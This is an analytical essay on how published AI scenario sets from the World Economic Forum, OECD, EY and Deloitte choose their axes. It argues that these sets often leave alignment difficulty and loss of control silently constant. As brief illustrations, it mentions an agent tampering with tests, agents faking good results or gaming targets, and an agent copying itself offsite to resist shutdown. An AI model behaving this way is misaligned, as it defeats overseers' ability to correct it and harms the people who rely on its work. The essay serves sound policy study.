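# How published AI scenario exercises choose their axes, and what the choice leaves out

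## How scenario exercises are built and what an axis is

A scenario exercise is a planning method in which a group writes several contrasting stories about the future and then asks how its plans would fare in each. Military planners and oil companies used it first. Governments, companies and think tanks now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and publish the results as scenario sets. Each set contains a handful of stories about what AI might do to a country or the world by some date, and readers are meant to use them together. The stories differ because the writers vary a few factors and keep the rest the same. An axis is one of the varied factors, expressed as a scale with two stated ends, such as slow and fast AI progress.

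Comparing the stories can teach a reader only about the factors that vary between them. If the stories differ in the speed of AI progress and in public trust, comparing them may teach a lot about those two factors but will teach little about, say, how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its developers intend. Scenario authors usually have room for two or three axes and several times as many candidates to choose from.

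### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives what its author expects to happen, often with a date or a probability, while a scenario describes something that might happen. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, call scenarios "more like hypotheses of different futures". One practical reason to prefer scenarios for long-range questions, according to the UK's Government Office for Science, is that forecasts built on past trends assume the world will stay broadly as it is.

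In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. They add that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that chance. They advise asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures, with forecasts as one input, instead of asking when human-level AI will arrive.

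Morgan and Keith, however, argued in 2008 that a few emissions scenarios without probabilities are not a useful basis for climate policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario work, reports both their objection and the view that probabilities suit a few quantitative variables better than detailed stories, which is the form most AI scenarios take.

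### From Shell to the two-by-two matrix

Researchers at RAND began using "scenario" as a technical term in the late 1950s, for the states of the world in which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform. The version that dominates today goes back to Pierre Wack, director of economics at Shell's French company. In 1968 Wack made a grid of four futures by crossing two uncertainties. One was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. Chermack writes in *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, the opening part of the handbook *Using Scenarios*, that no surviving notes explain how or why Wack picked those two.

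In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote a family of scenarios ranging from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Shell's leaders had already worked through the disruption scenario when the 1973 embargo came. Wack, however, recalled that the early sets, which were meant to cover a range of possible futures, interested managers a great deal but did not affect their decisions. He concluded that scenarios have to challenge managers' existing picture of the world.

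Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) then popularised the two-by-two matrix, in which two axes cross to form four quadrants, each with its own story. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current State of Scenario Development*, trace the technique to Wack, while Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, credit Jay Ogilvy, who founded the consultancy Global Business Network with Schwartz and others. Both may be right, since Wack did not develop his matrix in the kind of group workshop that consultants now run. Bishop and colleagues found that consultants and organisations had "latched onto" the matrix as the default for all their scenario work, although the paper sorts the available techniques into eight families.

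### The steps

The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for civil servants, has one of the clearest versions of the procedure.

A group first lists driving forces, meaning anything that could change the policy area, under headings such as political, economic, social and technological. Forces are more useful when they include a direction, such as "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". The group then charts each force by importance and certainty of outcome. Forces that are important and fairly certain call for action now. Forces that are important but uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and the group carries these into the scenarios. A force can therefore be left out of the scenarios either because the group thinks it is unimportant or because the group thinks it already knows the outcome.

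The next step is to choose the axes. The toolkit recommends starting with at least ten critical uncertainties and allots 45 to 60 minutes to reducing them to two axes. The two should be independent of each other, for instance one technological and one social. Sometimes two uncertainties stand out. If not, the group can combine several narrow ones into a broad axis, as the same office did for its Net Zero Society project. One axis in that project, "growth and tech progress", ran from low to high and covered productivity, the price of low-carbon transport and investment in well-insulated new homes. A compound axis like this puts separate uncertainties on a single scale, so a country with high productivity and dirty transport has no obvious place on it.

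The group then decides what each end of the axis represents. Chermack warns that yes-or-no ends tend to produce a good future, a bad future and more of the same, and recommends describing each end with three or four phrases. This makes for better stories, but it also makes compound axes more likely, because each added phrase can bring in another uncertainty. The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios* gives an example of an AI axis that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This axis combines speed with equity, so it has no place for AI that spreads quickly but enriches very few people.

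Crossing the two axes gives four quadrants. Participants work out what jobs, politics and daily life would be like in each one, and give it a name that does not reveal which future they prefer. Someone then writes each future up as a story. Detail makes the stories persuasive because of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more credible as it gains details, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

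### More than two axes

One axis gives a line, two give a matrix and three give a volume. FoAM, a network of arts and research studios that runs futures workshops, warns that participants struggle to keep more than two dimensions in mind. The number of combinations also grows quickly. If each axis has two ends, *n* axes give 2^*n* combinations, so 2 axes give 4, 5 give 32 and 6 give 64. Four scenarios cover every combination of 2 axes, but only an eighth of those for 5 axes and a sixteenth of those for 6. Adding a middle position to each of 5 axes raises the total from 32 to 243.

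Morphological analysis is the standard way to handle a large number of combinations. The analyst lists the positions each axis can take, lists the possible combinations, and removes the inconsistent ones. Checking positions two at a time is usually enough. Six two-ended axes give 60 such pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 16 of the 64 combinations. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' simplified version of Shell's problem, for example, an oil embargo needs a cartel that acts together, so the analyst can remove any future with both an embargo and a divided cartel. The analyst then has to pick a few of the remaining combinations to write up, which is a second selection after the choice of axes.

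Postma and Liebl argued in 2005 that when scenario builders strike out combinations as inconsistent, as they commonly do, they discard surprising or paradoxical developments. The European Environment Agency agrees that these judgements can be highly subjective. Two groups may disagree about whether a pair of developments is contradictory or just unusual.

### Putting a set to use

Officials stress-test a policy by checking it against each scenario to find the ones where it would fail. The UK government published five AI scenarios in 2026 for this purpose, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In backcasting, by contrast, a group starts from a future it wants and works out what has to happen to get there, according to FoAM's *Scenario methods*.

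Scenarios for stress-testing are often policy-off, meaning they assume that the government using them takes no new action. Otherwise the policy being tested would already be part of the scenario. Keeping policy out is hard in government work. Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) observe in *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* that policy and outside developments blur together more in the public sphere than in business.

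A no-regret policy is one that planners judge worth having in every scenario of the set, and "low-regret" is the weaker form. A robust strategy, a related idea, is one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Both labels depend on which scenarios are in the set. If AI systems follow instructions in every scenario, a policy can be called no-regret without anyone having asked how it would do if they didn't. There is also less evidence for scenario work than its popularity suggests. The European Environment Agency found no study that had thoroughly tested whether it leads organisations to robust strategies.

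### How groups settle on their axes

In the textbook account, ranking the forces reveals the two that are most important and most uncertain, and these become the axes. For *Practicing the Scenario-Axis Technique* (2006), Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt checked this account against a real project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, where they sat in on more than 20 meetings. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, the project team began with the textbook view, treated the axes as the "backbone" of the scenarios, and ran several rounds of a Delphi survey (a structured way of pooling judgments) to identify them. The stakeholders largely rejected the idea of having only two axes.

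So the team began describing the axes as a "building scaffold", useful for organising the workshops but to be removed once the stories were written. Some members wanted to keep them as a "foundation", partly for transparency and partly because some readers would expect to see them, though they conceded that no data could prove these two axes were the right ones. The ranking had not settled the choice of axes, and the team never resolved the disagreement. It published several documents that treated the axes differently. This is one project at one institute, and other groups may agree more easily, but it is the most closely observed example of the process in the agency's review.

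Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found a similar lack of agreement among scenario planners generally. Practitioners from the same school who use the same matrix read it either as a grid or as frames. Chermack illustrates the grid with axis ends such as yes and no, and the frames with axis ends such as more and less. Ramirez and Wilkinson think the method looks easy, and that this misleads unwary users.

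Groups also tend to choose axes that reflect what already worries them. In 1999 a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies, 11 of which used Shell's method or a variant of it. All 20 mostly extrapolated current concerns.

Defenders of the small matrix have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that they use it as a thinking aid and never meant it to map the future. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, by Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, presents scenarios as a way for organisations to reframe their strategies and cope better with uncertainty. The European Environment Agency's review partly supports this view, finding that the main effects often come more from building scenarios than from the published result. If so, the objection that four stories miss most of the possible futures carries less weight.

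The defence works best for people who took part in the exercise. Other people who read the published scenarios did not hear the argument over the axes, and may test their policies against the four stories anyway. An experiment in California hints at the risk. Water managers, technical staff and elected officials compared traditional scenarios with probabilistic forecasts and with scenarios computed from a model. They rated the traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and the most objective, even though these gave them less of the information they needed for planning.

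In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend scenario analysis to firms that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They note two limitations: the method gives no guidance on how to choose and combine driving forces, and the result "largely hinges on the knowledge and expertise of the participants".

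### Three uncertainties about AI

*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Suppose a company trains a programming agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes the tests, and the agent learns to tamper with the tests. Alignment is easy if a modest change in training stops the tampering and keeps working in stronger models, and hard if stronger models only get better at hiding it. The answer depends on the technology, so no government can decide it, though researchers may find it out.

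*Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. A small example would be an AI agent that copies itself onto computers outside the company that runs it and keeps working after the company tries to shut it down. Whether control is lost depends on what developers do as well as on how hard alignment is. Developers can avoid it when alignment is hard by holding back their most dangerous systems, and a careless developer could cause it by skipping alignment work that is fairly easy.

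*Actor concentration* measures how few companies, states or people control the most capable AI. It is high if two companies own every leading model, and low if fifty organisations in twenty countries run models of about the same strength.

Koessler and Schuett's suggestions for scenario work treat the number of AGI companies, model escape and misalignment very differently. The number of AGI companies is the first driving force they mention, and others include business models, regulation, the open release of models and relations between the United States and China. They list a model "escaping" onto the internet as an emergency to rehearse, and discuss misalignment elsewhere in the paper as a source of catastrophe. These lists are only examples, but alignment difficulty is not among the driving forces they propose to vary, even though the paper is about catastrophic risk from AI.

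## What it means to leave an uncertainty out

Whether Koessler and Schuett left out alignment difficulty depends on what "left out" means. Scenario authors can discuss a factor throughout and still give it the same value in every story. They can also vary how reliably AI systems follow instructions without using the word "alignment". Counting how many sets mention alignment would therefore be a nearly useless way to tell which ones leave it out.

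### Five statuses

An uncertainty can have one of five statuses in a given scenario set. Its status is the first on this list that fits.

1. It has its own axis. The publisher describes a scale whose ends differ only in this uncertainty, and at least two scenarios sit at different points on the scale.
2. It is part of a compound axis. The ends of an axis mention it alongside something else that could vary separately. To check, the reader tries to describe a future with the good end of one and the bad end of the other. If that future makes sense but does not fit anywhere on the axis, the axis is compound.
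3. It appears only in the stories. No axis mentions it, but at least one story includes it and the stories do not all agree about it. Usually the writers present it as a result of something else, such as a race between two countries.
4. It is held constant. Every story relies on the same answer. The authors do this openly if they say so and silently if they don't.
5. It is absent. No story mentions it or relies on any answer to it.

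*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains examples of two of these. One of its axes is compound, because it covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much damage malicious users do. The report also openly holds British policy constant by assuming no new action from the UK government in any scenario.

The hardest distinction is between a factor that is silently constant and one that is absent. A reader can test for this by switching the factor to its other extreme and checking whether the stories still hold. Take a story in which hospitals let AI agents schedule operations and order drugs, and waiting lists fall. The writers never mention alignment, but the story would no longer hold if the agents had learned to make waiting lists look shorter without treating more patients. Unless the writers also describe a big effort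 to make the agents reliable, they have assumed that alignment was fairly easy. If every story in the set relies on that assumption, alignment difficulty is silently constant. It is absent if the stories would be the same whether alignment was easy or hard, as would probably be true of a story about whether small farms can afford a weather-forecasting service.

Alignment difficulty should rarely be absent from a set of scenarios about advanced AI, because in most of them AI systems do important work that may or may not go as intended.

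### Borderline cases

Suppose a set of four stories has the speed of AI progress and public trust as its axes. In one of the two fast stories, AI systems hide their goals and resist being shut down. The other three stories don't mention loss of control, and it isn't an axis. A reader can learn little about it by comparing the stories, because no other story has the same speed and level of trust but keeps the AI systems under control.

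Alignment difficulty needs a separate check in the same set of scenarios, and its status may be different. If companies in a scenario lose control of AI because they skipped safety tests to win a race, readers can't tell whether alignment was hard.

An axis covers whatever varies between its two ends, and its label can wrongly suggest that a factor is included or left out. For example, an axis called "safety" that runs from many deepfakes to few has nothing to do with alignment. Expressing worry about misalignment in a foreword doesn't change the factor's status either, unless the foreword states an assumption about it. "We assume that AI systems do what their developers intend" would explicitly hold the factor constant.

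Some publishers use more factors than they put on their chart. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is built on a framework with more factors than its summary lists. CFG plots the five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development is, and cautions that these dimensions "are not precisely defined". Concentration still counts as an axis, because readers can see roughly where each scenario sits on it. A factor from the wider framework should count as an axis only if the publisher states where each scenario sits on it, because otherwise readers can't use it.

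An exercise can also leave out an uncertainty by assuming the bad outcome in every scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of AI crises in four classes, one of which is loss of control. Within that class, the scenarios differ in how concentrated the AI capability is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Officials could use these scenarios to plan a response to loss of control, but not to compare ways of preventing it, because control is lost in all of them.

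Tied axes count as separate axes because the problem with them is which combinations the authors kept. If two readers still disagree after applying the tests, they should record the status more favorable to the publisher. This makes a finding that many sets omit an uncertainty less likely to rest on harsh reading.

### Drivers and outcomes

An uncertainty can have its own axis and still be the wrong thing to vary. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes sort the parts of a planning problem into four groups. Exogenous uncertainties are factors outside the planner's control that may determine whether a plan works. Policy levers are the actions the planner can take. Measures are the standards for judging the results, and relationships describe how the other three connect.

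In their worked example, sustainable growth, they counted the environment's resilience as an uncertainty and environmental quality as a measure. Scenarios that varied only how clean the air turned out to be would be a poor test of a pollution law, because clean air could come from a strict law or from an environment that absorbs pollution well.

Alignment difficulty is an uncertainty in this sense, or a driver in the language of scenario planning, because nobody chooses it. The level of safety reached is an outcome that depends on difficulty, effort and luck. Effort can be a driver or a lever, depending on who is planning. It is a driver for a British official, who has little say over how much safety research American companies do, and a lever for those companies, which decide how much to do.

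*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes unusually clearly what an axis for difficulty would look like. Anthropic wrote that building safe advanced systems could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible", and divided this range into three cases. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, safety requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed. In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable, as a matter of empirical fact. Anthropic was planning its own research and did not develop these cases into full scenarios, but the ends of the range are clear enough for someone else to do so.

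Researchers still disagree about where the truth lies on this range, and such disagreement makes a factor a critical uncertainty. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers had so far been working "on easy mode", with models that were not yet really superhuman.

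Effort also seems to matter a great deal. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under the plan with the most political will and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, but even if the gap were much smaller, the level of safety reached would be weak evidence of how difficult safety is to achieve.

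An invented example shows the trouble this causes for a planner. Suppose making AI safe takes a fixed number of units of research, so that safety is high if developers do at least that many and low if they do fewer.

| World | Units needed | Units done | Safety reached | With half the effort | With double the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | High | High | High |
| B | 6 | 6 | High | Low | High |
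| C | 6 | 3 | Low | Low | High |
| D | 20 | 6 | Low | Low | Low |

A planner whose scenarios vary only in the safety reached cannot distinguish A from B, or C from D, even though the right policy differs within each pair. The developers in A could safely halve their research, but the same cut in B would be a disaster. Doubling the research would be enough in C but far too little in D, where it may be wiser not to build the system at all. Luck can also mislead the planner. Suppose the developers in another world need 6 units of research and do 3, but their system's flaw happens not to show before the scenario ends. That world also scores high, so a planner might conclude that 3 units were plenty.

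Scenarios with one axis for difficulty and another for effort would separate all of these cases. An outcome axis, such as the level of safety reached, can still be good enough for testing emergency responses, though nearly useless for deciding how much to spend on prevention. A team deciding how to restore power after AI systems fail needs to know how bad the failure could be, and may not care much whether the safety problem was hard or a company made too little effort to solve it.

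### The defence from scope

The best defence of leaving an uncertainty out is that a scenario set with room for two or three axes has to leave out nearly everything. A set about AI and jobs will probably leave out pandemics, birth rates and the price of copper, and nobody complains. The same reasoning would allow it to leave out loss of control, unless there is a reason to treat that uncertainty differently.

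Adding alignment could also make the set worse. If AI systems disable the banking system in one of four stories, a labour ministry will learn very little about retraining grants from that story and will have only three others to use. The labour economists who write such sets may have no special insight into alignment and could write a bad story about it, so it is reasonable for them to leave the subject to someone else. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, for instance, aims only to explore how AI innovation might advance or slow down. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues organise their explanation of why forecasters disagree about AGI around AI capability, the speed at which AI spreads, and how suddenly its abilities grow. Alignment is not one of their headings, which seems fair in a report largely about timing.

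I think this defence is right about many sets, but it has a condition attached.

Leaving a factor out is harmless only if adding it would not change how the policies being tested, including doing nothing, rank against each other.

If the labour ministry is choosing between two retraining grants, both run by human staff, misaligned AI would probably damage both about equally, so the jobs set can ignore it. But the ministry might instead be choosing whether benefit claims should be decided by human caseworkers advised by AI or by AI agents acting alone. Suppose the agents score 9 out of 10 and the caseworkers 6 if the agents behave as intended. If the agents learn to meet their targets by pushing eligible people off benefits, they score 1 and the caseworkers 5. A set in which the agents behave as intended in every story would always rank them first. The same four stories can therefore safely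 leave out misalignment when the ministry is choosing a grant, but not when it is choosing who decides benefit claims, so a set's title isn't enough to tell which uncertainties it can omit.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes use regret to measure this kind of mistake. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the score of the best available policy in that future. Using the agents has a regret of 0 if they behave and 4 if they don't, while using the caseworkers has a regret of 3 if the agents behave and 0 if they don't. They think the ideal collection of futures would include every plausible one in which at least one candidate policy might fail. The futures most worth adding are often those in which some policy has a large regret.

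Alignment difficulty clearly fails the harmlessness test for policies on AI development itself. Anthropic expected to act differently in each of its three cases. If alignment proved easy, it might shift effort towards helping policymakers with problems such as changes in the balance of power. If alignment proved close to impossible, it would try to convince the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

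A defender of small sets could answer that almost any factor would change some ranking somewhere, so no set could ever pass. This is fair, and the RAND paper accepts much of it. It says that planners must in practice judge which futures should weigh more heavily, and that this judgement is partly moral and political. But it also says that planners should finish the exercise knowing which futures they have implicitly treated as unimportant. That standard is much easier to meet, and a set of scenarios about jobs could meet it with one sentence saying that AI systems follow instructions in every story.

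Planners who skip this step can prepare too much for some threats and too little for others. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. Planners also cannot cite scope to justify omitting a factor that is central to the exercise's purpose. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AGI companies focus their scenarios on catastrophic risks from AI, and a company that followed this advice would struggle to justify leaving out alignment difficulty.

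### Which sets qualify

The five statuses are meant for scenario sets that meet three conditions. AI has to be the main subject, which rules out general studies of the future of work or defence that include a chapter on AI. The publisher has to name the axes or drivers in its own document, because otherwise two readers could disagree about what they are. The set has to date from 2023 or later.

GO-Science developed the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, but the cover is dated January 2024 and the web page was last updated in April 2025. The set qualifies on any of these dates, but 2023 is the fairest for judging what GO-Science could have known.

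The requirement for named axes probably favours careful publishers, since authors who explain their method may also have thought harder about what to include. It also excludes private work. Koessler and Schuett suspect that AGI companies already use scenarios to inform business decisions, but outsiders cannot check which uncertainties those scenarios vary.

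## Scenario sets built on the pace of AI progress and readiness to use it

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a two-by-two matrix with axes for AI advancement and workforce readiness. AI advancement means the pace and scale of progress in the abilities and autonomy of AI systems, and it runs from incremental to exponential. Workforce readiness means how many workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy, and it runs from limited to widespread.

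### Jobs in 2030

In Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and workers are ready for it. Many occupations disappear, some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", and the world economy grows at close to double-digit rates. In The Age of Displacement, AI advances just as fast, but schools and training systems don't keep up. Businesses automate because they can't find skilled people, technology does more than half of all work tasks (up from 22 percent in 2025), and unemployment rises sharply.

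In both the Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress, AI advances slowly. In the Co-Pilot Economy, an investment bubble has burst, and companies use AI to help a well-trained workforce while keeping people in the main decision-making roles. In Stalled Progress, the workforce lacks the skills to use AI, only a few companies and regions gain much, and many displaced workers end up in less secure service and gig jobs.

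The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and consultations with its network of chief strategy officers, the executives who plan a company's long-term direction. It thanks 32 outside contributors by name, most of them from companies such as Siemens, Volkswagen, Repsol and Anglo American. One is Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist known for his work on automation and jobs. None of the 32 comes from a company that builds the leading general-purpose AI models or from an organisation that works on AI safety.

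Concentration of control comes up most clearly in the Age of Displacement, where "a handful of state-like companies" control the main AI models, the computing power and the data. They determine what automation costs and who gets access to it. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. AI advances equally fast in both stories, so on the matrix they differ only in how well trained the workers are. Training may explain part of the contrast, since an employer without skilled staff depends more on its suppliers. But a well-trained workforce would not stop two companies from owning all the best models, and no story in the set combines ready workers with concentrated AI. Concentration of control is therefore a detail of the stories and not one of the matrix's axes.

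Loss of control is harder to code, though on a generous reading it appears in the stories too. In the Age of Displacement, some businesses hand all their decision-making to AI agents with little or no human oversight, and the Forum lists "weakening control over AI agents" among the top risks of Supercharged Progress. But neither story has agents working against the people who deployed them, and a company that has stopped checking its agents may still be able to switch them off.

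Alignment difficulty does not vary across the four scenarios. In the Age of Displacement, unsupervised agents deliver immense productivity gains. Most of those gains would vanish if the agents had learned to fake good results, so the scenario is plausible only if alignment is easy enough that agents do roughly what their owners want without supervision. The slow scenarios require less of the technology because people check more of the work. None of the four relies on alignment being hard, and the Forum never mentions this assumption.

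Factors that appear only in the stories are also easy to lose when someone shortens the stories. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, which summarises the set for a wider audience, keeps the lack of oversight but drops the state-like companies. It could hardly have dropped workforce readiness, because removing that axis would leave only two stories.

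### Geopolitics and the spread of technology

The World Economic Forum had opened the same series a month earlier with *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), a set about the world economy. Its axes are the geopolitical context, either stable or volatile, and technology adoption, either "fast and widespread" or "slow and concentrated". The technologies include robotics and quantum computing, so this barely counts as an AI scenario set, although AI appears in its stories more than any other technology.

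In Digitalized Order, the United States and China reach a "grand bargain", new technology spreads well beyond the leading firms, and global growth passes 4 percent a year. Cautious Stability is just as calm politically, but AI disappoints investors, only a few "superstar" companies adopt it in earnest, and growth stays at 2 to 3 percent. In Tech-based Survival, the world splits into hostile blocs that each adopt technology quickly, partly to cope with broken supply chains. In Geotech Spheres, the blocs are also hostile, but they adopt technology slowly. Governments restrict access to key technologies and focus on military uses, while inflation reaches double digits.

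The choice of axes seems to follow a survey of chief strategy officers that the World Economic Forum ran in July and August 2025. It asked which global trends would most affect the strategy of multinational companies over the next five years. Only 25 people answered, and they could pick several trends. The commercialisation of AI and other new technologies got 18 votes, and geoeconomic fragmentation got 13. These two trends correspond to the two axes. Talent shortages and workforce change, the basis for the readiness axis in the jobs set, got 6 votes, fewer than government intervention in the economy.

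The published results cover nine trends, including demographic change and the green transition. None is about whether people can control AI or who owns it, so neither subject could have ranked first. The about 60 people the Forum thanks for their help might not have added these subjects either. Many work for energy and industrial companies such as ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies and Eni, and again none works for a leading AI developer.

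The adoption axis puts speed and spread on one scale. If banks and software companies automated most of their work within two years while hospitals and farms hardly changed, adoption would be fast but concentrated, and the matrix has no cell for that combination.

"Concentrated" here also refers to how few businesses use the technology, whereas *actor concentration* refers to how few control it. If every company rented its AI from the same two suppliers, control would be extremely concentrated. But because adoption would be widespread, that future would sit at the same end of the axis as Digitalized Order, in which falling costs and new entrants spread the benefits. Actor concentration appears only in the stories, for instance when the Forum warns that a single country could become a chokepoint in Tech-based Survival.

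The dangers in this set come from people who misuse technology, wage cyberwarfare or spread disinformation. No AI system acts against its operators' wishes, and the fast-adoption scenarios depend on AI working as intended across much of the economy. The scenarios therefore all share the same unstated assumptions about how hard alignment is and whether people lose control of AI.

### One axis and eight variants

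In its February 2026 paper on AI trajectories, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) varies only how far AI capabilities advance between 2025 and 2030. It rates nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each.

The four scenarios also have a more concrete measure, the length of task that AI can finish at least half the time. Length is the time a human expert would need for the task.

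| Scenario | Software task AI can finish in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after its golden era |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

For Progress Stalls, the OECD assumes that task length levels off at twice its 2025 value. The other figures extend a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long and complex a task AI systems can complete. The length of software tasks they could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and fairly small changes to that rate produce very different scenarios. At the original rate, task length doubles between eight and nine times in five years, growing nearly 400-fold. In Progress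 Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last (7 months, then about 9, then about 12), so task length doubles slightly fewer than five times in five years and grows less than 32-fold. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

Each scenario has two variants, and six of the eight variants change which abilities improve. Forgetful AI is creative and handles multi-step tasks, but it can't durably learn anything new after training. Digital-Only AI is excellent at office work but has very limited physical abilities. The other two variants, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, extend the Progress Accelerates scenario to higher levels of ability. None of the variants changes whether AI does what people intend.

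This comes from the questions the OECD asked, not the experts it chose. It interviewed nine, including Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. But the eight interview questions were about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much human involvement it would need, and when it might exceed human performance. The OECD would have had to change these questions to get a different set of scenarios, whereas the Forum might have got one by inviting different people.

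The OECD scenarios leave out alignment difficulty, which is unusual for scenarios about advanced AI. They describe what AI systems can do and mostly stop before anyone relies on them for anything important, which is also why they leave out loss of control. Nearly all of the text would stay the same whether alignment was easy or hard. One exception is a sentence in Progress Continues about AI systems working within bounds that people set, but even there the capability scores would not need to change.

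The stories also leave out the concentration of AI development in a few companies, although the OECD discusses it in an earlier chapter. That chapter observes that capital, computing power and talent are concentrated in a few companies, which could speed up or slow down progress. The paper therefore treats concentration as a possible cause of the pace of progress, but does not address how the effects of a given pace would differ depending on how many companies owned the technology.

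All this is compatible with the paper's stated purpose, which is to give policy discussions a "baseline". The OECD does not claim that the scenarios cover every plausible future. A health ministry could start with the Progress Continues scenario and add its own assumptions about reliability, suppliers and staff. It would be wrong to treat the four scenarios as complete and conclude that it need only consider the pace of progress.

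### What the consultancies vary

EY, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, has published its "four futures of AI" in several versions for different audiences. EY describes them as plausible paths for technology, regulation and market power by 2030. According to EY's *Unlocking Possibilities*, the futures came from an analysis of "emerging signals and trends" rather than from crossing axes.

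EY's four scenarios look like a baseline with three departures. In Growth, the baseline, AI improves and spreads steadily. Transform takes technology to an extreme, with artificial general intelligence that, in EY's short definition, "reshapes enterprises without humans". Constraint takes regulation to an extreme, and Collapse does the same with market power. This design makes it fairly easy for readers to see which factor makes each story different. But three drivers with two ends each would give eight combinations, and those left out include a monopoly that controls artificial general intelligence.

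EY's *Will government shape AI’s future — or will AI shape government?*, the version for American public officials, covers concentration more than any other set discussed so far. Its Collapse story is entirely about concentration. One platform or a tight oligopoly controls the AI models and infrastructure that the government depends on, and leaving becomes very expensive. But EY doesn't say how concentrated AI is in the other three stories. An axis needs a stated position in every story, so actor concentration appears in the stories but doesn't count as an axis.

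Constraint begins with scandals, safety incidents and harmful errors in the late 2020s. EY does not say whether the errors come from misaligned AI, poor data or careless use. Governments respond with stricter rules, which work well enough to keep AI on what the firm calls "a shorter leash". People can still correct AI systems in this scenario, as they can in the other three. Transform assumes that far more capable systems produce scientific breakthroughs and better public services, which would be a strange assumption if alignment were very hard. EY's introductory page, *The Four Futures of AI*, names AI safety as a risk, but loss of control and alignment difficulty do not vary across the four scenarios, and EY does not state this.

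Deloitte, another large consulting firm, states its method more explicitly. Its *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise* uses a matrix of two uncertainties, which the firm chose after interviewing its AI specialists and looking at surveys of businesses. One is "stakeholder outcomes", meaning the economic, social and workplace consequences of introducing generative AI. Like other outcome axes, it doesn't show what caused the result. If a scenario has happy employees and rising profits, an executive can't tell whether the managers did a good job or the technology was easy to manage.

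Deloitte helpfully states that it sets aside the cost, regulation and continued advancement of generative AI to focus on how companies use the technology. From that one sentence, readers can tell that the scenarios are not suited to planning for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The Forum includes no similar statement about alignment.

Deloitte has a separate scenario set about AI agents in the workplace, and one of its two uncertainties is whether organisations will treat agents mainly as labour or as infrastructure. A single company partly controls this, because its managers can decide how to treat their own agents but not how competitors treat theirs. At both ends of the scale, organisations put agents to work, so the scale has no position for agents that resist being managed.

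### How the sets compare

| Set | Axes or drivers | Alignment difficulty | Loss of control | Actor concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, jobs | AI advancement; workforce readiness | Silently constant | Only in the stories | Only in the stories |
| World Economic Forum, world economy | Geopolitical context; technology adoption | Silently constant | Silently constant | Only in the stories |
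| OECD | Capability progress | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EY | Technology; regulation; market power | Silently constant | Silently constant | Only in the stories |

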